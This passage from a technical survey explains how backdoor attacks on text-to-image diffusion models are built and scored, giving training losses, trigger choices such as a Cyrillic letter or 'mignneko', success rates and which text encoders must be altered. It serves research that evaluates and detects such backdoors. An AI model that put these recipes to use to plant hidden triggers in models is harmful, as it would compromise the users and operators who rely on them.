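where W is the clean matrix, W̃ the altered one, cᵢ the embedding of one wording of the trigger and c* the embedding of the target caption. Chen and colleagues used 11 wordings and 800 training steps. They then tested the attack on 100 new wordings written by GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and reported a success rate of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

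This much fits the common formula, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, but the utility term is unusual. It covers only fragments of the trigger captions, such as "the cat in the yard", and requires the altered matrices to produce the same outputs for them as the clean matrices. The loss does not include unrelated captions, such as ones about boats or kitchens.

The fragments are there because a caption can partly match a semantic trigger. A caption about a cat chasing a butterfly in an unspecified place contains most of the trigger, whereas a Cyrillic letter is either present or absent. When Chen and colleagues removed the utility term, 77.8% of incomplete captions activated the backdoor. With γ = 0.5, the share fell to 3.0%. Raising γ to 1 cut it to 0.3%, but also lowered the success rate on full triggers to 95.9%. In a separate breakdown by missing element, captions that left out the yard still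 activated the backdoor 17.8% of the time, while unrelated captions never did. Random MS-COCO captions would almost never include such near misses, so SemBD could get a perfect score on a utility test that uses them, even if incomplete triggers activate the backdoor, which is its most likely fault.

The expression y ⊕ τ fits SemBD less well because it assumes that the attacker inserts a trigger τ into an ordinary caption y. In SemBD the whole caption is the trigger, so removing it leaves no matching clean caption for comparison and no other details to count in the generated image. An evaluator could write longer captions, perhaps adding a red bicycle beside the cat, and check whether the bicycle appears on Mars, but this would be a new test whose results would not be comparable with the benchmark's existing scores.

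SemBD's target is closest to ObjectRep's, but SemBD has the same problem as RickRolling because it replaces the entire scene. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 100% for SemBD and 97.6% for RickRolling. This difference does not make SemBD the stronger attack, because RickRolling is designed to redirect any caption that contains the trigger letter, while SemBD only has to redirect different wordings of one scene.

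### What must match before ranking two scores

Three groups have tested EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its success rate was 61.1% in the benchmark, 98.3% in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues and 100% in those of Chen and colleagues. PaaS scored below EvilEdit in both 2026 papers, at 82.5% and 74.5%. In the benchmark, PaaS scored higher than EvilEdit when it used Textual Inversion (88.7%) but lower when it used DreamBooth (51.3%). Some of these differences probably come from the captions. Lyu and colleagues used "a photo of a cool car" for every triggered image, while the benchmark used more varied descriptions of everyday scenes.

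Before ranking two scores, an evaluator should check the following:

- Both attacks put the trigger in the same kind of input, and respond to a similar range of inputs. An attack on any caption containing "dog" does not match an attack on one scene.
- Both have the same target type and the same target within it. Replacing one object does not match replacing the whole caption.
- Both start from the same version of the same model. Their quality scores also use the same clean reference.
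- The test uses the same captions or noise samples, and the same sampler with the same number of steps. If a trigger works only in some captions, the evaluator applies the same rule for excluding the rest. Struppek and colleagues, for example, tested only captions that contained the letter to be replaced.
- The same judge scores both sets of images, with the same questions and the same rule for what counts as success.
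- The evaluator knows which version of each attack produced the score and how its loss weights were set, and neither attack received much more tuning than the other.
- Both attackers have the same access, or the ranking states the difference. The altered component may differ, but the results should name it.

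## Scoring an attack: success, preserved content, clean quality and cost

An evaluator can score two attacks once they match in trigger, target, model and test inputs. One score is rarely enough, because an attack that always produces its target may also remove content described in the rest of the caption, degrade the model's ordinary images or take days to install. The table lists the usual measures and the targets they suit. "Triggered images" come from inputs with the trigger, and "clean images" come from the same backdoored model without it.

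| Measure | What the evaluator compares | Attacker wants | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Triggered image with the target picture | Low | ImageFix; ImagePatch, inside the patch only |
| Share under an MSE threshold | The same | High | The same |
| ASR | Triggered image with a description of the target | High | Every target type, given a suitable judge |
| Target CLIP score | Triggered image with the target caption | High | ObjectAdd, ObjectRep, StyleAdd |
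| PSR | Triggered image with the rest of the caption | High | ImagePatch, ObjectAdd, ObjectRep, StyleAdd |
| ACC | Clean image with its caption | High | Any text-to-image model |
| Benign CLIP score | Clean image with its caption | High | Any text-to-image model |
| FID | A set of clean images with a reference set | Low | Any model |
| LPIPS | Clean image with the unmodified model's version of it | Low | Any model with an unmodified original |
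| Runtime and data used | Nothing; the evaluator records them | Low | Any attack |

### Comparing pixels with a fixed picture

When the target is one stored picture, the evaluator knows exactly what the model should produce. The mean squared error (MSE) between a triggered image x and the target picture y is

MSE(x, y) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (xⱼ − yⱼ)²

where n is the number of pixel values, or 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A perfect copy has an MSE of 0. Papers normally report the mean over many triggered images.

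An evaluator can instead choose a threshold φ and count the images that fall below it:

share under threshold = (number of triggered images with MSE < φ) / N

where N is the number of triggered images. The mean and the share can put two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose each attack generates ten triggered images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Attack A copies the target almost perfectly seven times, with an MSE of 0.001, and produces an unrelated picture three times, with an MSE of 0.4. Attack B produces a badly faded but recognisable copy every time, with an MSE of 0.11.

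| | Mean MSE | Share under 0.1 | Share under 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1207 | 70% | 70% |
| Attack B | 0.11 | 0% | 100% |

B has the lower MSE on average. With a threshold of 0.1, A has a success rate of 70% and B has 0%. Raising the threshold to 0.12 brings B to 100% and leaves A at 70%, although the images are the same. An attacker who needs an exact copy would prefer A, while one who needs only a recognisable copy would prefer B. An evaluator should therefore fix the threshold before the test and publish the spread of errors along with the mean.

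One clear advantage of the threshold is that it ignores differences too small to see. InviBackdoor's MSE was about 70 times higher for its hat target than for its cat target. But the typical error per pixel is the square root of the MSE, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is about 1.4% of the range for the hat and 0.2% for the cat. Both would look like perfect copies, and any sensible threshold would count both as successes.

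A model that collapses and produces plain grey pictures can also get a better mean MSE than one that sometimes fails to respond to the trigger and generates a good picture of something else. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25 against any target, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. The three unrelated pictures from attack A have higher MSEs than that.

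For a patch, the evaluator must compare only the pixels inside it. If the patch covers a sixteenth of the image, the rest shows a scene that should differ from caption to caption, and errors there would far outweigh those in the patch.

### Deciding whether the target is there

The other targets allow many correct images, so a judge has to look at each one. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a general model. Let sᵢ be 1 if the judge finds the target in triggered image i and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is

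ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

The share under an MSE threshold is the same formula with pixel error as the judge.

Testing an attack on more images measures its ASR more precisely, which makes smaller differences between attacks detectable. If an attack succeeds half the time, the ASR measured on 100 images will fall within about 10 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. With 1,000 images, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. A five-point gap between two attacks tested on 100 images each is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

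The CLIP scores need no yes-or-no decision. CLIP has an image encoder, I, and a text encoder, T, which produce vectors that point in similar directions when an image and a text match. The target CLIP score is

(1/N) · Σᵢ cos(I(xᵢ), T(y*ᵢ))

where xᵢ is a triggered image and y*ᵢ is the caption the attacker would like the model to follow, such as "a cat on a bench". The benign CLIP score uses the same formula with clean images and their own captions.

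Raw CLIP scores are hard to interpret because even a good match usually scores only around 0.3. Two more runs on the unmodified model provide reference points. For example, if its pictures of dogs on benches score 0.25 against "a cat on a bench" and its pictures of cats on benches score 0.31, an attack that scores 0.29 is two thirds of the way from the lower score to the higher one.

CLIP reduces a whole picture to one vector, so a small change can have little effect on the score. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect triggered captions from a low similarity between the caption and the image. Scores for captions with and without the trigger separated clearly for VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture, but overlapped heavily for BadT2I and EvilEdit, which change only part of it. With BadT2I's style backdoor, the detector flagged 32% of captions with the trigger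 and 36% of those without it, which is no better than guessing. A target CLIP score may do better because it compares the image with the attacker's caption instead of the user's, but it would still be unwise to rely on it for a patch in one corner.

### Asking GPT-4o about the picture

Lin and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge. Their procedure extracts details from the caption, such as objects, numbers, colours, actions and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question about the generated image. The score is the share of yes answers.

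Take the caption "Three black dogs running on the beach" and a backdoor that turns dogs into cats. The trigger is a Cyrillic о in "dogs". For ASR, the question is whether the image shows a cat. For PSR, the preservation success rate, the questions cover everything except the dogs: are there three animals, are they black, are they running, and are they on a beach? Suppose the model generates four images from the triggered caption:

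| Triggered image | Cat? | Three? | Black? | Running? | Beach? | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three black cats running on a beach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| One black cat sitting on a beach | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| One white cat asleep on a sofa | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 of 4 |
| Three black dogs running on a beach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |

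Three of the four images show a cat, so ASR is 75%. Ten of the sixteen other answers are yes, so PSR is 62.5%. In general,

PSR = (1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of non-target details that survive in triggered image i.

For ACC, the user types the ordinary word "dogs" and the image should match the whole caption, so ACC adds a fifth question: whether the image shows dogs. Suppose the model draws three black dogs running on a beach and then, on a second try, only two. The first image gets five yes answers and the second gets four, so ACC is 90%. A ViT classifier that checks only for a dog would count both images as fully correct.

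When captions have different numbers of details, the evaluator must choose how to average. Suppose one image keeps both of its details and another loses all eight. Averaging the two images' scores gives a PSR of 50%, while pooling the ten answers gives 20%. The formula above averages over images, so a long caption counts no more than a short one.

The main advantage of this kind of judge is that a new target requires only a new question rather than a newly trained classifier. A ready-made ViT typically has only 1,000 labels, and none of them covers a watercolour style, an unfamiliar logo or an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. GPT-4o can answer questions about all of these. Its individual answers also show whether an attack tends to fail to preserve the number of animals, their colour or the whole setting.

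BlackMirror supports asking about particular objects. Li and colleagues had an open model answer questions such as "Does the image contain [object]?" and checked the answers across five variations of each caption. Averaged over eight attacks, their detector caught 95% of triggered captions and falsely flagged 15% of the others. The detector based on CLIP similarity caught 72% and falsely flagged 43%. Part of the improvement comes from using several captions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions.

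### Success and preservation in the same image

ASR and PSR are of little use separately. An attack can have a high ASR even when the images lose the rest of the caption. A trigger that does nothing has an ASR near zero, but its PSR is as high as the unmodified model's because the model still depicts the rest of the caption. In the beach example, the picture of three dogs is a failed attack, but it still adds four yes answers to PSR.

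Even together, the two scores don't show whether the same images did well on both. Suppose the four images had instead been two that each showed three black cats running on a beach, one of a single black cat sitting on a beach, and one of a white dog asleep on a sofa. ASR would still be 75% and PSR 62.5%. But this attack is better, because the one image where it failed is also the one that lost the other details.

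To see how far apart two such attacks can be, multiply sᵢ by pᵢ for each image. The product is the share of other details kept if the target is present, and zero if it is absent. Call its mean over all images the joint score, J. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so

(1 − sᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ) ≥ 0

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

sᵢ · pᵢ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ − 1

and averaging over the images gives J ≥ ASR + PSR − 1. For the upper limit, multiplying a number by something between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger. Each product is therefore no larger than sᵢ and no larger than pᵢ, and J cannot exceed ASR or PSR. Together,

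max(0, ASR + PSR − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(ASR, PSR)

With an ASR of 0.75 and a PSR of 0.625, the joint score J lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The first set of images scores (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375, and the second scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625, so both limits are attainable.

When ASR and PSR add up to at least 1, the width of this range is 1 minus the larger score. If either score is 98%, J is known to within two percentage points. If both are 50%, J could be anything from 0 to 50%, so the two published scores are almost no help in estimating how often the attack does what its designer wanted.

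Dividing J by ASR gives the average share of details kept in the images that show the target, which is 50% for the first set and 83% for the second. J differs from the share of perfect images. In the first set, only one image in four has a cat and all four other details.

The bound assumes that ASR and PSR come from the same images and that PSR averages over images. If an evaluator measured ASR on 1,000 images and PSR on a different 100, sampling error could push the true joint score slightly outside the range. Anyone with the judge's answers can instead compute J directly, without further evaluation.

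### How well the judges agree with people

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and CLIP with human raters on 200 images that backdoored models had generated from captions rewritten by the paper's defence. Three people judged whether each image showed the attacker's target, and the majority view counted as correct. GPT-4o matched it on 98.5% of the images and CLIP on 99%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the defence had removed most of the targets before the images were judged. By GPT-4o's judgements, the nine triggers succeeded about 10% of the time on average in this setting. If the sample drew evenly on all nine, only about 21 of the 200 images showed a target, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with people about 90% of the time. By the same estimate, more than three quarters of the targets came from one VillanDiffusion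 trigger, "latte coffee". VillanDiffusion replaces the whole picture, so those images were probably easy to judge.

Agreement of 98.5% is well above 90% and is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can tell whether an obvious target is present. Nobody asked the raters about the rest of the caption, so the result is not evidence about PSR or ACC.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the agreement does not hold in every setting. Chew and colleagues also tested UFID, a defence that looks for captions whose images stay suspiciously similar when the wording changes. On short captions with the EvilEdit trigger "beautiful cat", the success rate under UFID was 99% with CLIP as the judge and 11% with GPT-4o. For a Textual Inversion backdoor with the trigger "beautiful car", the rates were 82% and 0%. Without a defence, both attacks scored 100% with either judge. If CLIP and GPT-4o scored the same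 images, their scores cannot both match human judgement here. UFID looks largely ineffective against these two attacks when CLIP is the judge, but highly effective when GPT-4o is.

*Awakening the Hydra* has a broader comparison with human raters, covering ACC as well as ASR, although its automatic judge is CLIP rather than GPT-4o. Eight attackers poison the same model in turn. For each backdoored model, one person judged each of 100 images.

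Human and CLIP measurements of ASR were often close. For RickRolling on LAION captions, they differed by at most 1.2 points, whether the attackers had poisoned 50 concepts or 500. Measurements of ACC sometimes differed much more. With 500 poisoned concepts, people judged that 77.2% of clean images from a model attacked with BAGM, another text-to-image backdoor, matched their MS-COCO captions, compared with 34.2% when CLIP was used. With 250 concepts, BAGM and Nightshade, a data-poisoning attack, both had an ACC of 48.3% when measured with CLIP, but 78.4% and 61.0%, respectively, when people judged the images.

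Some of this may come from the threshold. An image passed the CLIP test if its similarity to the caption was above the 25th percentile for clean images, so a quarter of the images used to set the threshold should fail. But the unmodified model scored between 94.4% and 95.9%, so the threshold presumably came from a different set of images. The results table also lists identical figures for EvilEdit on all three datasets, which looks like a copying error. Small differences elsewhere in the table therefore deserve little weight, but a gap of 43 points is too large to dismiss for that reason. Matching a whole caption seems harder to judge automatically than spotting a target, and GPT-4o's PSR and ACC scores need to be tested separately against human raters.

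### What the questions can miss

For a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats, BackdoorDM's ASR question covers whether a cat is present, but not whether the dog is gone. A picture of a dog and a cat on a bench would therefore count as a successful replacement, although it is what an ObjectAdd attack should produce. The PSR questions don't reveal the error either, because they leave out the dog.

The BlackMirror detector uses a language model to list the objects in the caption and a vision-language model to list those in the image. It then looks for new objects, which appear only in the image, and lost objects, which appear only in the caption. If the caption describes a dog on a bench and the image shows a cat there instead, the cat is new and the dog is lost. An evaluator could make the same check by also asking "Is there a dog?" and counting a replacement only if the answer is no.

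Without scores for the unmodified model, readers may also blame the attack for errors the model already made. Image generators make mistakes even without an attack, especially with numbers of objects. Suppose the unmodified model preserves 80% of caption details and the backdoored one preserves 78%. The attack lowered the score by two percentage points, but a reader who sees only the 78% might blame it for 22.

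Such mistakes were common in BlackMirror's experiments. When Li and colleagues treated every added or missing object as a sign of a backdoor, they falsely flagged an average of 93% of captions without a trigger, and 100% for seven of the eight attacks. A typical false alarm was a tree that the caption didn't mention. Some of the errors came from the vision-language model. When it described each image several times and only objects in at least half of the descriptions were kept, false alarms fell by about five points on average for the object-replacement attacks. A judge that answers each question only once may therefore give some answers that it would not repeat.

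The unmodified model also gives ASR a baseline. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of the images that show a cat, and wrongly reports a cat in 10% of those that don't. The measured rate is then

measured ASR = 0.95 · (true ASR) + 0.10 · (1 − true ASR)

A judge might recognize 95% of the images that contain a cat and wrongly report a cat in 10% of those that don't. An attack that truly succeeds 5% of the time would then get a measured attack success rate (ASR) of about 14%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would get 86.5%. To estimate the false positive rate, the evaluator can give the same triggered captions to the unmodified model and count how often the judge reports a cat. The count will include a few images that contain a cat by chance, which also belong in the baseline.

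The questions about one image also depend on each other. If an evaluator asks "Are there three cats?", "Are the cats black?" and "Are the cats running?", a picture without cats gets three noes for one missing object. Asking about "animals" instead of "cats" reduces the problem, but a picture of an empty beach would still fail all three. The main object therefore counts several times in the score, while the beach counts once.

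This dependence also makes results look more precise than they are. Four questions about each of 100 images produce 400 answers. If the correlation between answers about the same image is 0.5, those 400 carry as much information as 160 independent ones. For a PSR of 60%, the standard error is then about 3.9 percentage points rather than 2.4. An evaluator can account for this by calculating one score per image and estimating the uncertainty from the spread of those scores.

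OpenAI can also change or withdraw GPT-4o. If it did, a researcher who tested a tenth attack could not be sure that its score was comparable with the first nine. The method does not depend on GPT-4o, however. In their conference abstract, Lin and colleagues describe it as an evaluation based on a multimodal large language model (one that accepts images as well as text), without naming a particular model. BlackMirror runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, with two consumer graphics cards. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and run the same version years later, although it may make more mistakes than GPT-4o.

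The released BackdoorDM results include GPT-4o's evaluation logs, so readers can check how it scored each attack. Saving the generated images as well lets a later evaluator ask a new judge the same questions about them. If the two judges give similar answers, attacks scored by either one are roughly comparable; otherwise, the evaluator has to rescore every attack with the new judge.

### Quality without the trigger

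ACC and the benign CLIP score measure whether clean images match their captions. FID measures something else. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content and texture. The evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers, for a set of clean images (1) and a reference set (2). Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

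where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average images, and the second compares how the images vary. FID works for unconditional models because it doesn't use captions. It tends to be higher when the sets are small, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same number of images and the same reference set.

FID ignores captions, which is a serious weakness for text-to-image models, because a model could draw beautiful pictures of the wrong things and still get a good score. Results for VillanDiffusion in *Awakening the Hydra* come close to this. On LAION captions, the unmodified model had an FID of 18.7, and human raters judged that all of its images matched their captions. After attackers poisoned 50 concepts with VillanDiffusion, FID rose only to 20.74, but the share of matching images fell to 35.8%. A text-to-image comparison should therefore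 report ACC or a benign CLIP score next to FID.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two individual images. The evaluator gives the backdoored model and the unmodified one the same clean caption, starting noise and sampler settings, and measures how different the results look:

LPIPS(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/mₗ) · Σₖ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₖ(x) − fₗₖ(x₀))‖²

x is the backdoored model's image and x₀ the unmodified model's. A trained vision network processes both. fₗₖ is its normalised response at layer l and position k, mₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and wₗ holds weights learned from human judgements of similarity. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

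LPIPS can reveal small changes that FID averages away, but it measures change, not quality. If the unmodified model generates a dog facing left and the backdoored model generates an equally good dog facing right, LPIPS rises. It would also rise if the extra training improved the model. High ACC with high LPIPS may therefore mean only that the backdoored model generates different but equally suitable images. If ACC falls and LPIPS rises, the backdoor or the training that installed it has probably damaged the model.

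### Time and data

Runtime is the time needed to install the backdoor. Hours alone can mislead because attackers use different numbers of processors. BadT2I took two hours on four processors and RickRolling took 100 seconds on one, so BadT2I took 72 times as long but used 288 times as much processor time. Even the second ratio is approximate if the processors are different models, so a fair test runs every attack on the same hardware.

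The reported time should also include all the work the attack needs. InviBackdoor learns its trigger during training, and Hydra, the attack in *Awakening the Hydra*, searches for suitable trigger words before it trains the image generator. Leaving out this work would make the attacks look faster than they are. Time spent generating or collecting pictures of the target should count too.

To describe how much data an attack needs, papers often report the poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that carry the backdoor. In a training set of 50,000 pictures, 2,500 poisoned pictures give a ratio of 5% if they replace clean ones and about 4.8% if they are added. The number and kind of poisoned examples are more informative than the ratio, since 5% could be 50 pictures in a small set or millions in a web-scale set. A poisoning ratio means little for attacks that use no training pictures,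 such as RickRolling and EvilEdit.

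## Testing caption triggers: how distinct the trigger must be

A caption trigger reaches the denoiser only as part of an embedding. If the text encoder gives "a dog on a bench" almost the same embedding with the trigger as without it, the denoiser will probably treat the two captions alike. An attacker can retrain the encoder to push the two embeddings apart, but otherwise needs a trigger that already changes the embedding enough for the denoiser to tell the captions apart. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues tested which of ten triggers worked with an unchanged encoder.

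### Training the denoiser on the wrong picture

Their attack is close to ordinary training. The program takes a picture and its caption from the training set and gives the denoiser two tasks. In one, the picture comes with its own caption. In the other, the attacker's target picture comes with the same caption plus the trigger. The loss is

L = γ · ‖ε − ε̃(xₜ, t, E(y))‖² + α · ‖ε − ε̃(x′ₜ, t, E(y ⊕ τ))‖²

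where xₜ comes from the training picture, x′ₜ from the target picture, and E is the text encoder, which stays frozen. The other symbols are those of the formula of Lin and colleagues, with β at zero. In both terms the denoiser has to estimate the noise ε.

The captions vary while the target picture stays the same, so the trigger is the only part of the caption that reliably predicts the target. Generation starts from ordinary noise, so this attack doesn't need the second noising process that an attacker adds to the training for a noise trigger.

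Chou and colleagues presented this as the first demonstration that a caption could trigger a backdoor in a text-to-image model with an unmodified text encoder. BadT2I, published the same year, also trains only the U-Net, so the two groups seem to have reached the idea at about the same time. Replacing the text encoder with a clean copy would not remove either backdoor.

### Ten triggers, two datasets

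Chou and colleagues trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50,000 steps, with one training picture per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. They set α and γ to 1 for every example, so the clean and poisoned tasks counted equally.

The researchers tested the attack on two captioned datasets: CelebA-HQ-Dialog, which contains celebrity faces, and a set of 833 pictures of Pokémon characters. They trained on 90% of each dataset and kept 10% of the captions for testing. They generated images from the held-out captions with and without the trigger, and measured the pixel error against the target picture and the share of images under an error threshold. To compute FID, they used 3,000 random captions for the faces and the whole caption set for Pokémon.

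The triggers included ordinary words such as "fedora" and "anonymous", the phrase "latte coffee", the rare strings "sks" and "mignneko", and rows of repeated emoji. One target picture showed a cat and the other was labelled "Hacker". The table gives the results for the seven triggers made of letters. The first number in each cell is the share of images that counted as the target when the caption contained the trigger, and the second is the share when it did not.

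| Trigger | Faces, hacker target | Faces, cat target | Pokémon, hacker target | Pokémon, cat target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mignneko | 100% / 1.0% | 99.8% / 7.0% | 100% / 15.7% | 99.6% / 13.3% |
| fedora | 100% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 7.4% | 100% / 11.6% | 96.0% / 13.7% |
| spying | 99.6% / 0.8% | 99.9% / 7.5% | 100% / 17.7% | 65.1% / 28.1% |
| latte coffee | 100% / 1.8% | 63.5% / 4.1% | 100% / 4.4% | 99.2% / 11.2% |
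| cat | 100% / 0.9% | 52.7% / 4.8% | 90.4% / 64.7% | 70.3% / 13.3% |
| sks | 100% / 0.5% | 99.5% / 5.5% | 88.8% / 75.5% | 28.1% / 16.5% |
| anonymous | 80.9% / 2.0% | 4.1% / 6.0% | 88.4% / 77.9% | 22.9% / 17.7% |

A working backdoor produces the target often when the caption contains the trigger and rarely when it doesn't. By that standard, "mignneko" and "fedora" worked in every test. The emoji triggers worked on faces, with at least 98% success, but on Pokémon with the hacker target, the target also appeared for 29% and 37% of captions without the trigger.

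To explain the differences, Chou and colleagues computed the caption similarity of each trigger:

similarity = cos(E(y), E(y ⊕ τ))

A similarity of 1 means that the encoder gives the clean and triggered captions embeddings that point in the same direction. As similarity rose, the pixel errors for clean and triggered captions converged. At the high end, the model generated the target about equally often with or without the trigger.

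### Why similar embeddings produce a mixture

Suppose the encoder ignores the trigger completely, so that both captions have the same embedding c. The two terms of the loss now give the denoiser the same caption input with different pictures behind it. It cannot satisfy both, and the squared error is smallest when it averages the two correct answers, weighted by how likely each is. For a noisy picture z, the best estimate is

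ε̃(z, t, c) = (1 − w) · D₁(z, t) + w · D₂(z, t)

where D₁ is the best estimate if z came from an ordinary training picture and D₂ the best estimate if it came from the target. The weight is

w = α · q₂(z) / (α · q₂(z) + γ · q₁(z))

where q₁(z) and q₂(z) are the probability densities of z among noisy ordinary pictures and noisy target pictures.

At the start of generation, z is almost pure noise and is equally likely under the ordinary and target distributions, so w is α/(α + γ), or one half if the weights are equal. As the sampler removes noise, z moves towards either an ordinary picture or the target, and w approaches 0 or 1. Each finished image is therefore either ordinary or the target, and with equal weights about half should be the target.

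The denoiser receives c with or without the trigger, so it behaves the same way in both cases. The attack then fails because the trigger has no effect and a user who types an ordinary caption gets the attacker's picture half the time.

The published results fit only part of this account. For "anonymous" and "sks" on Pokémon, the rates with and without the trigger were fairly close, as it predicts, but none was near one half. With the hacker target, 75% to 89% of the images counted as the target, and with the cat target only 16% to 28% did.

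The share could differ from half because the embeddings are similar but not identical, or because a small adapter may not learn the ideal estimate. Guidance could also change the share. Stable Diffusion normally runs with this setting, which exaggerates the caption's effect at each step by extrapolating from the estimate made without a caption. If a caption yields the target half the time and an empty caption hardly ever does, guidance would push the share well above half. That might explain the hacker results, but it would make the cat results harder to explain.

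The damage to utility was easier to see. With "anonymous" as the trigger and the hacker target on Pokémon, FID was 184, compared with 50 for the clean model. A user who checked its image quality would reject that model. With "mignneko", FID was 70 for the hacker target and 57 for the cat.

On faces, most of the backdoored models had a slightly better FID than the clean one, for example about 20 for "mignneko" against 24.5. Chou and colleagues suggested that the varied features of the face dataset caused this. The extra training alone could also have improved the FID if the clean model was not trained on those faces.

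### The case of "anonymous"

Chou and colleagues used two triggers to illustrate the role of caption similarity. "Mignneko" has low similarity on both the face and Pokémon datasets and works on both. "Anonymous" has low similarity on faces, where they reported that it works, but high similarity on Pokémon, where it fails.

The target picture changes along with the dataset, which weakens the "anonymous" comparison. The main Pokémon results use the cat target, but the paper's description of "anonymous" on faces fits only the hacker target, for which the trigger succeeded 80.9% of the time. With the cat target on faces, it succeeded 4.1% of the time, less often than the target appeared without the trigger.

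Caption similarity depends on the encoder, the captions and the trigger, not on the target picture. "Anonymous" therefore had the same similarity in both face experiments, yet one backdoor worked and the other failed completely. The failure also looked nothing like a mixture, since the target hardly ever appeared.

The success of two other triggers depended on the target in the same way. On faces, "latte coffee" and "cat" succeeded every time with the hacker picture but only 63.5% and 52.7% of the time, respectively, with the cat picture. The cat picture may have been harder for the adapter to learn in the time available, although "fedora" and "mignneko" worked reliably with it.

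The trigger "sks" worked on faces with both target pictures and failed on Pokémon with both, so the dataset seems to matter. But the datasets differ in their subjects and in how often training repeats each picture, as well as in how similar their captions are. At one picture per step, 50,000 steps of training use each Pokémon picture about 67 times, but each of the 30,000 faces in CelebA-HQ fewer than twice.

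The threshold makes the Pokémon results somewhat uncertain. Even with "mignneko", more than 13% of clean images counted as the target. Some of these may be real leaks, where the backdoor fires without its trigger, and some may be ordinary Pokémon pictures with a low pixel error. A baseline from the unmodified model would separate the two. The published tables contain a row with no trigger, but its error scores for the two target pictures are identical to three digits, which is very unlikely for different pictures and suggests a copying mistake.

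### What one similarity score hides

Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every caption to 77 positions and gives each position its own vector. Caption similarity reduces all of these to one number. Suppose the vectors have equal length and a trigger replaces two of them with vectors perpendicular to the originals, leaving the other 75 unchanged. The similarity is then 75/77, or about 0.97. A trigger that turned all 77 vectors by 13 degrees would get the same score.

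These two changes could have different effects on the denoiser. Cross-attention lets each part of the image give most of its weight to a single vector, so two new vectors could be easy to detect even though the overall similarity is high. A small change to every vector might be harder to separate from the normal variation between captions. The similarity score also doesn't account for the other captions in the training set, and "cat" is a less distinctive trigger if ordinary captions often mention cats.

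With only ten triggers, the correlation could also come from another property of the triggers, such as how rare the word is. The experiment also used only whole pictures as targets, so it doesn't show how distinct a trigger must be for a backdoor that stamps a logo in the corner or changes the style. Such a backdoor might need a more distinct trigger because it must also preserve the caption's content, or a less distinct one because the change is smaller.

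A controlled test could vary the similarity directly. The denoiser only receives an embedding, so a researcher could blend the clean and triggered ones:

c(λ) = (1 − λ) · E(y) + λ · E(y ⊕ τ)

At λ = 0 the trigger has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has its full effect. The researcher would train one model for each of several values of λ and generate images from the clean and blended embeddings. The dataset, target picture, adapter size, number of passes over the data, sampler and guidance would stay the same. Repeating the test with several targets and random seeds would show how much the results vary for reasons other than similarity.

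The mixture explanation can also be tested without a new trigger. If it is correct, lowering α from 1 to one third at λ = 0 should reduce the share of target images from 50% to 25%, at least without guidance. To separate the effect of the dataset's size from that of its content, the researcher could train on 833 of the faces and check whether "sks" still works.

### Changing one text encoder out of three

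An attacker who retrains the text encoder does not need a distinctive trigger. RickRolling can use a Cyrillic о because training moves the embedding of a caption containing it to wherever the attacker wants. But if a model has several encoders and the attacker changes only one, the denoiser still receives embeddings of the user's caption from the others.

In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Its three encoders are CLIP-L (123 million parameters), CLIP-G (695 million) and the language model T5-XXL (almost 4.8 billion). They backdoored each encoder separately with RickRolling's loss, then generated images with every combination of altered and clean encoders, seven of which include at least one altered encoder.

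The trigger was always a Cyrillic о, and the attack had four types of target: replacing the whole caption, replacing a dog with another object, changing the style, or turning "pointing" into another action such as holding or touching. Lin and colleagues' five target types do not include replacing an action. The table lists the smallest set of encoders that performed about as well as all three. It also gives results for MELT, a version of the attack that trains small adapters on the same encoders instead of all their weights.

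| Target | Encoders needed | Success, all weights trained | Success, adapters only | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

For whole-caption attacks, altering both CLIP encoders gave a success rate of 70%, and also altering T5-XXL raised it to 98%. The difference may arise because a clean T5-XXL still encodes the user's scene and the denoiser sometimes follows it. More surprisingly, altering CLIP-G alone was enough to replace a dog, even though the other two encoders still encoded one. So the attacker doesn't need every encoder to respond to the trigger, and the number required depends on how much of the image has to change.

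The adapters contained at most 0.2% of the parameters in the three encoders, so the size of a modern text encoder is not much of an obstacle to this attack. The one- and two-point differences between adapters and full training are too small to show that either is better. Chen and colleagues used only 50 MS-COCO captions for the whole-caption and style attacks, with five target captions and four styles.

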